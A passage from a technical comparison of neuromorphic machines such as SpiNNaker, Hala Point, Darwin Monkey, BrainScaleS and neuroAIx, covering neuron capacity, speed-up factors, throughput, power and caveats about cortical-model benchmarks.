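The faster run used 12 boards with 10,368 cores, or about seven neurons per core. At that density, the full SpiNNaker machine would hold about 7.7 million neurons, not the billion often given as its capacity, which assumes about a thousand per core. The cortical model is harder to simulate than the designers' usual case because it has nearly 4,000 synapses per neuron and advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

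Its successor, SpiNNaker2, has 152 cores per chip and was designed in Dresden and Manchester. In 2025 Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico installed a machine with 1,152 of these chips. Its stated capacity is about 175 million neurons, again assuming about a thousand neurons per core.

Sandia also has Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024. It has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. Intel says it can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain, and smaller networks up to 200 times faster. This compares neuron speeds, as the machine has only about 1% as many neurons as a brain. It also has only about 111 synapses per neuron, and if each neuron had 10,000, its synapses would be enough for 12.8 million neurons.

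Intel's speed-up factor of 20 for Hala Point appears to be a rating based on the hardware's capacity. Intel gives a peak of 240 trillion neuron updates per second, or about 209,000 per neuron. A model with 0.1-millisecond steps needs 10,000 updates per neuron for each second of brain time, so the peak rate would allow a speed-up factor of about 21. Intel says it didn't design Hala Point for modelling brains, and the factor of 20 is not comparable to a measured run of the cortical model.

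In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, a machine with more neurons than Hala Point. It has 960 chips, over 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, and uses about 2,000 watts. It has about 50 synapses per neuron, even fewer than Hala Point.

### Why large, densely connected networks run slower

For a digital machine, a simple formula relates speed to size:

speed-up factor ≤ B / (N × s × r)

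B is the number of synaptic events the machine can handle per second, N is the number of neurons, s is the number of synapses per neuron and r is the average firing rate. Doubling N, s or r halves the maximum speed. Adding processors raises B only if they can exchange spikes fast enough.

The time constants of an accelerated analog machine set its speed, so a large network runs as fast as a small one if it fits. When a network needs more connections than the available routes can carry, it loses synapses instead of slowing down. Users therefore can't trade speed for connections as freely as they can on SpiNNaker.

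Shared wires make the conflict between speed and network size worse. If a link can carry 100 million spikes per second and each neuron fires at 10 Hz, the link can serve 10 million neurons in real time but only 1,000 at 10,000 times real time.

Signal delays would also become a problem in a very large BrainScaleS machine. At a speed-up factor of 10,000, a one-millisecond delay in the brain becomes 100 nanoseconds, during which light travels about 21 metres through optical fibre. If each of the 2.3 million wafers took up 0.1 cubic metres with its supporting equipment, they would fill a cube about 61 metres wide. Neurons connected by more than 21 metres of fibre would therefore need to be ones whose signals take longer than a millisecond in the brain.

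Smaller transistors would fit more synapses on each wafer. The first BrainScaleS wafer uses a 1999 manufacturing process with a nominal feature size of 180 nanometres. At 28 nanometres, the same area could hold about 41 times as many synapses if every part shrank in proportion. Analog circuits usually shrink less than that, because capacitors need area and very small transistors vary more. Even with 41 times as many synapses per wafer, a human brain would take about 57,000 wafers.

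In the table, the wafer's power is the worst case that Schmidt and colleagues assume. The power figures for SpiNNaker and neuroAIx are the energy per synaptic event in Senk and colleagues' review multiplied by the number of events per second. NeuroAIx is the 35-board machine that runs the cortical model 20 times faster than real time. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Speed-up factor | Power |
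|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikey, FACETS prototype | 384 | 10⁵ | Up to 100,000 | – |
| BrainScaleS wafer, full capacity | 200,000 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 10,000 | Up to 2,000 W |
| BrainScaleS wafer, reduced cortical model | 7,712 | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 10,000 | Up to 2,000 W |
| BrainScaleS-2 chip | 512 | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 1,000 | – |
| neuroAIx, cortical model, 2023 | 77,169 | 3 × 10⁸ | 20 | About 920 W |
| SpiNNaker, cortical model, 2018 | 77,169 | 3 × 10⁸ | 0.05 | About 210 W |
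| SpiNNaker, cortical model, 2019 | 77,169 | 3 × 10⁸ | 1 | About 580 W |
| Neurogrid | 10⁶ | Billions, with shared circuits | 1 | 3 W |
| SpiNNaker2 at Sandia, stated capacity | 1.75 × 10⁸ | – | 1, by design | – |
| Hala Point, stated capacity | 1.15 × 10⁹ | 1.28 × 10¹¹ | 20 | Up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey, stated capacity | Over 2 × 10⁹ | Over 10¹¹ | – | About 2,000 W |

A high speed-up factor doesn't necessarily mean a high throughput. The BrainScaleS wafer ran its reduced model 500 times faster than neuroAIx ran the full one, but it handled only 8.5 times as many synaptic events per second (162 billion compared with 19 billion). Even the wafer's throughput is less than a fiftieth of the lowest estimate for the human brain, 10¹³ events per second.

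Papers also use conflicting terms for speed. Senk and colleagues report a "real-time factor", the time a simulation takes divided by the brain time it covers. This is the inverse of the speed-up factor, so their figure of 20 for SpiNNaker in 2018 means the simulation ran 20 times slower than real time. In computer science, "speedup" often means how much faster a program runs on many processors than on one.

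The cortical model may also make some machines look faster than they would be when simulating learning. Senk and colleagues note that giving all the synapses in a group the same strength doesn't change the model's standard test results. A machine can therefore save memory by storing one weight per group, or by regenerating connections as Feng and colleagues did. Neither shortcut would work in a network that learns. Schmidt and colleagues expect analog hardware to have a larger advantage in simulating learning, since its synapses can measure spike timing as they work, but their comparison did not include learning.
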